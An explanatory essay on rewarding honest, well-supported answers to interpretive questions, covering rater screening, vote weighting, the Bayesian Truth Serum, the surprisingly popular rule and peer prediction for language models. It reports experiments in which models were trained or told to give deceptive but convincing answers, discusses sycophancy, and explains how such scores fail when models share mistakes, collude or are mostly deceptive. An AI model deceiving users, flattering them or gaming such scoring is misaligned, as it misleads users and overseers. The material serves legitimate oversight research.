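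Developers can avoid part of this problem by testing raters on questions that have settled answers. A rater who doesn't know that "diurnal" means daily isn't ready to judge readings of Wordsworth's poem. For Sam's text, raters should at least be able to say what he wrote and what Leah had told him. These tests exclude people who haven't understood the material without requiring raters to agree about what it means. Developers should also say whose judgement the reward follows, because "most people" and "most Wordsworth scholars" may give different answers.

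### When one reading is better supported

An answer with two motives isn't always fairer than an answer with one. Suppose Sam had texted the friendlier version, which ends "have a great time." If 90 of 100 careful raters thought he was being friendly, an answer that gave equal space to annoyance would mislead Leah. Fu and colleagues' reward could still favour that answer. If the reference list contained both readings, an answer with only the friendly one would get half the marks for coverage, while an answer with both would get full marks. Their training data makes this more likely, because they used a language model to add views until every situation had at least five.

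The developer could weight each reading by its share of the votes, so that the friendly reading earned 0.9 and the annoyed one 0.1. Including the annoyed reading would then always add slightly to the reward, even if the answer exaggerated its importance. To prevent that, the reward also has to depend on how the answer describes the evidence. Raters could read only the chatbot's answer and estimate how well the text supports each reading. The developer could then compare their estimates with those of careful readers who had seen the text, and reduce the reward for an answer that made the two readings sound equally likely.

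Vote shares are only a rough guide to how well the text supports a reading, because many raters can make the same mistake, as some probably did about the loom. Chua and colleagues claim that a single ranking can't separate valid less popular answers from invalid ones. Raters should therefore have to point to the words they think support a reading, and other raters should check whether those words do.

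How much space a weak reading deserves also depends on what the user asked. A student who wants to know the main interpretations of "A slumber did my spirit seal" should hear about Brooks and Bateson but doesn't need to hear about Davies, but one who asks whether "She" has to be a girl should hear about Davies first.

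## Scoring honest answers without an answer key

Votes about Sam's text show how people read it only if raters vote for what they think. If a developer pays a bonus to raters who match the majority, a rater who finds "Fine, do what you want" friendly but expects most people to hear annoyance can expect to earn more by choosing "annoyed". A proper scoring rule would remove this incentive, but it needs a known outcome to score against, and there is none here because nobody has asked Sam what the text meant.

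In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a behavioural scientist at MIT, published the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that scores each person's answer using other people's answers instead of the outcome.

### Answers that are more common than predicted

Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. The first part of their score depends on the answer they gave:

$$\ln\frac{\text{share of people who gave this answer}}{\text{average predicted share}}.$$

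The average prediction is a geometric mean, computed from the average of the predictions' logarithms. Suppose 100 readers say whether the ending of "A slumber did my spirit seal" is horrifying or consoling. Thirty say horrifying, and the average prediction was 15 percent, so each of them scores $\ln(0.30/0.15) = \ln 2$, or about 0.69. The other 70 say consoling, and the average prediction was 85 percent, so each of them scores $\ln(0.70/0.85)$, or about −0.19. The minority scores higher because its reading is more common than people predicted.

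The second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. It is zero for a reader who predicts the split exactly and negative for everyone else. A reader who predicted 15 and 85 percent would lose about 0.07.

The options need to include "the lines support both readings". Otherwise a reader who thinks so has no honest answer to give.

### Why honesty pays

People tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Suppose all the readers start out believing that either 60 percent or 20 percent of people find the ending horrifying, and that the two are equally likely. A reader who finds it horrifying will then think 60 percent is the likelier figure and predict a share of 50 percent. A reader who finds it consoling will predict 33 percent. If the group is very large and everyone else is honest, these are the scores that each reader can expect for their answer:

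| What the reader thinks | If they say "horrifying" | If they say "consoling" |
|---|---|---|
| The ending is horrifying | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| The ending is consoling | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Both readers do best by telling the truth. Prelec proved that this holds generally under certain assumptions. Everyone must start with the same beliefs about how opinion might divide (a common prior) and update them by the rules of probability. People's opinions must be independent once the overall split is fixed, and people with different opinions must draw different conclusions about the split. The group must also be very large. Each person then does best by answering honestly if everyone else is honest, but may not if the others lie. The person running the survey doesn't need to know the common prior.

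None of these assumptions involves a correct answer, which makes the method attractive for interpretive claims. Prelec's laboratory has applied it to artistic judgements as well as medical diagnoses and political forecasts, according to MIT's *Bayesian truth serum*.

### From honest answers to correct ones

Prelec and two colleagues later proposed using the same information to find the right answer, by choosing whichever answer is more popular than people predicted. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this "surprisingly popular" rule with the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Suppose 80 percent of people wrongly say yes and predict that 95 percent will agree. The other 20 percent know that the capital is Harrisburg but expect most people to get it wrong, so they predict that 80 percent will say yes. The average prediction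 is then 92 percent for "yes" and 8 percent for "no". Because 20 percent actually say no, the rule chooses "no", which is correct.

The rule works here because the minority knows a fact that the majority lacks and can anticipate the majority's mistake. For the poem, the rule would select "horrifying", but the 30 readers who gave that answer have read the same eight lines as everybody else. If 2 percent of readers accepted Davies's theory about "She" and the average prediction was half a percent, his theory would score $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, which is higher than both famous readings. That score would show that readers had underestimated how many people accepted the theory, but it wouldn't show that Davies was right.

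### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply a related method, called peer prediction, to language models. It scores whole passages of text, and nobody has to state a prediction. Several models answer the same question, and each takes a turn as the source, whose answer is being scored, and as the target, whose answer has to be predicted. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely the target's answer is, first without seeing the source's answer and then after seeing it. The source's score is

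$$\log \Pr(\text{target} \mid \text{source}) - \log \Pr(\text{target}).$$

If the source's answer raises the expert's probability from 20 to 50 percent, the source scores $\ln 2.5$, or about 0.92. If the answer misleads the expert into lowering the probability to 10 percent, the source scores about −0.69. A model's final score is its average over all targets and experts. The expert also sees a few earlier questions with both models' answers, so it can learn how the target usually responds. The expert can be much weaker than the models it helps to score.

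Better-informed people can predict less-informed people's answers more easily than the reverse. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with a geometry puzzle in slides for a talk. A circle of radius 1 that rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3 turns four times, but most people say three. Someone who understands why the answer is four can guess that others will say three, whereas someone who believes it is three has no reason to predict four. If all the models and experts share a prior, honest answers are an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher score.

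To test the method in training, Qiu and colleagues first taught a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Training on an AI judge's verdicts recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

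They also used the scores to evaluate models without further training. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, Llama models with 405 billion parameters tended to score higher than those with 70 billion, which tended to score higher than those with 8 billion. In another test, they told some models to give false but convincing answers. AI judges did worse than chance at spotting the deception when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, but peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were over 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the source because it can't work out the answer alone, so a misleading source does more damage to its predictions.

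A stronger expert can make the scores worse. When the participants had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on questions with known answers. A developer can't do that with poems whose meaning is disputed, and an expert chosen for its results in mathematics might be a poor choice for scoring interpretations of Wordsworth.

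### What carries over to interpretation

All these experiments used questions with correct answers, which the researchers hid from the scoring method and used afterwards to check accuracy. Across subjects, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 for mathematics and 0.66 for science and technical subjects as a whole. It was 0.33 for other subjects and only 0.02 for the humanities, where scores were almost unrelated to accuracy even though the questions had an answer key.

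A developer can still calculate the score for an interpretation, since that requires only the models' texts. The theorem about honesty also applies if its assumptions hold, because it compares a model's report with its private answer, not with the truth. However, the evidence about accuracy doesn't apply to interpretations.

A developer could test directly whether peer prediction detects insincerity on a question with no agreed answer. The developer would ask several models in neutral terms how they read the poem, then tell some of them to argue for the reading they had rejected. If those models scored lower, peer prediction would have detected their insincerity. The test would need models with stable readings, as the MASK benchmark needed models with stable beliefs.

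### Keeping an answer under pressure

The closest thing to a test on subjective questions comes from research on sycophancy. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the Bayesian Truth Serum as a training reward to stop a model from adopting a user's opinion included in the prompt. They sampled 64 responses from the model to the same question and treated them as if they came from 64 people. Each response gave an answer and predicted how people would answer.

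Before training, a model with 3 billion parameters changed its answer to 23 percent of true-or-false questions when a user stated an opinion. After training, it changed 4 percent, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80 to 93 percent. Three of the five small models in the study scored about the same on this test after training. The theory doesn't explain why a version of the reward that scored only the predictions worked nearly as well as the full reward on the 3-billion-parameter model.

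The training material used by Mytsyk and colleagues included debates with no correct answer, in which a user repeatedly disagreed with the model. For these debates, they measured how long a model kept its first answer. This is a weak measure of honesty because a model that never changed its answers would score perfectly. They write that their results "say nothing about correctness", since the reward would preserve a mistaken belief as readily as a true one.

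A group that always says the opposite of the truth would also get the same reward as one that always tells the truth. If every response swapped "horrifying" and "consoling" and changed its predictions to match, the scores would stay the same. Mytsyk and colleagues expect training to lead to honesty because ordinary chatbots start out close to it.

For Leah's question, a reward like this might stop a chatbot from saying that Sam is angry just because she seems to think so, but it wouldn't stop it from giving her only one reading.

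### When models share a mistake

Answers can help predict each other without being true. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave language models random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, yet some pairs of models made similar choices, with correlations as high as 0.35.

Suppose two models use each letter equally often and agree on half the strings. An expert that has learned this will give the target's letter a probability of 25 percent at first. After seeing the source's letter, it will give that letter 50 percent and each of the others about 17 percent. The source's average score is then

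$$0.5\ln\frac{0.50}{0.25} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.167}{0.25} \approx 0.14.$$

The score is positive even though no choice was correct. Similarly, two chatbots could score well because both had learned to treat "Fine" as a sign of anger.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also found that when more than one model got a mathematics problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53 percent of the time. Models were better at predicting what other models would say than at identifying what was true. On 35 very hard expert questions, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80 percent of the time, but on other sets of questions it did no better than chance. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proposes an inverse version of the surprisingly popular rule for combining language models' answers, and gives an example in which it beats both the original rule and a majority vote. But a developer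 can't tell whether to trust the surprisingly popular reading of a disputed poem or the opposite reading without some other way of knowing which is better.

Letting models discuss the question may not help. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that discussion led some groups of small models to agree confidently on false claims.

Qiu and colleagues reply that their method does more than reward similarity. It still worked when honest and deceptive models were equally numerous, and when the models came from different families. But in one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half the participants were deceptive. The method held up better with a much smaller expert. Models that honestly share a misreading could cause the same problem.

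### When models share one reading

Models trained on similar text may all arrive at the same interpretation, even if none of them makes a mistake. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the answers of 105 language models. Of the 15 models with the most unusual answers, 13 gave a unique answer no more than 8 percent of the time. Unique answers are bound to be rare among so many models, and a one-word answer is much simpler than a reading of a poem, but the result gives little reason to expect that adding another model will add another reading.

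If every respondent says the ending is consoling and predicts that all the others will say the same, the Bayesian Truth Serum gives each a score of zero. It doesn't reward their agreement, but it also gives them no incentive to look for Brooks's reading.

Peer prediction can also discourage an original reading. Suppose only one model finds that "She" could refer to the poet's spirit. Reporting this won't help an expert predict what the other models wrote, so the model may score better by repeating the usual account. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest a large, varied group, so that there is always a chance that another member has found the same reading. They describe this remedy, and a similar one for collusion, as closer to heuristics than to robust solutions. Human critics could join the group and add readings that the models lack.

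### When readers come from different traditions

Critics trained in different schools are unlikely to share a prior, and without a common prior the Bayesian Truth Serum can reward lying. Suppose a reader finds the poem's ending consoling but studied with followers of Brooks. She expects 40 percent of the group to call it horrifying and the rest to call it consoling, but thinks the group's average prediction for "horrifying" will be only 15 percent. She expects "horrifying" to score $\ln(0.40/0.15)$, or 0.98, and "consoling" to score $\ln(0.60/0.85)$, or −0.35. This gives her an incentive to misreport her view. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, call the assumption of a common prior a significant obstacle to using peer prediction.

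Qiu and colleagues proved a theorem that relaxes this assumption for their method. Models and experts may have different priors, provided that all the priors are independent draws from one population and don't differ without limit. The theorem guarantees that nobody can expect to gain more than a small amount, $\epsilon$, by lying, as long as the number of models and the number of experts are both at least

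$$\frac{16(I_0 + L_0)}{\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{I_0 + L_0}{\epsilon} + \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}\right).$$

Here $I_0$ limits how strongly one model's answer can bear on another's, $L_0$ limits how far apart the priors can be, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible answers, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If $I_0 + L_0$ is 2, $\epsilon$ is 0.1, $\delta$ is 0.05 and there are four possible answers, the formula requires about 1,500 models and 1,500 experts. If an answer can be any text of up to about 1,000 characters, it requires more than a million of each. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, so honesty may be rewarded in much smaller groups. But the training experiment used only four models and one expert, so the guarantee does little to explain its success.

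The theorem also requires a single population, so it wouldn't apply if all the experts were New Critics and the models had learned from historical scholars. A developer could score each tradition separately, comparing New Critics only with New Critics. That would make a common prior more plausible, but somebody would have to decide which tradition each reader belonged to, and the scores couldn't show which tradition's reading of the poem was better.

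### Where such scores could help

These methods are most useful for finding out what people or models think. A developer could ask raters how they read Sam's text and how they expect others to read it, and pay them by Prelec's formula instead of for matching the majority. A rater who found the text friendly would then have less reason to hide that reading, and the developer would get a more accurate picture of how readers are divided. Raters who don't know or trust the formula might still give the answer they expect from the majority, so the developer would have to explain why honest answers earn more.

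Neither the scores nor agreement between models would show whether the text supports those readings. But a later version of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' paper, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, suggests treating such agreement as a possible sign that a question needs extra checking, such as looking up evidence or asking a person.
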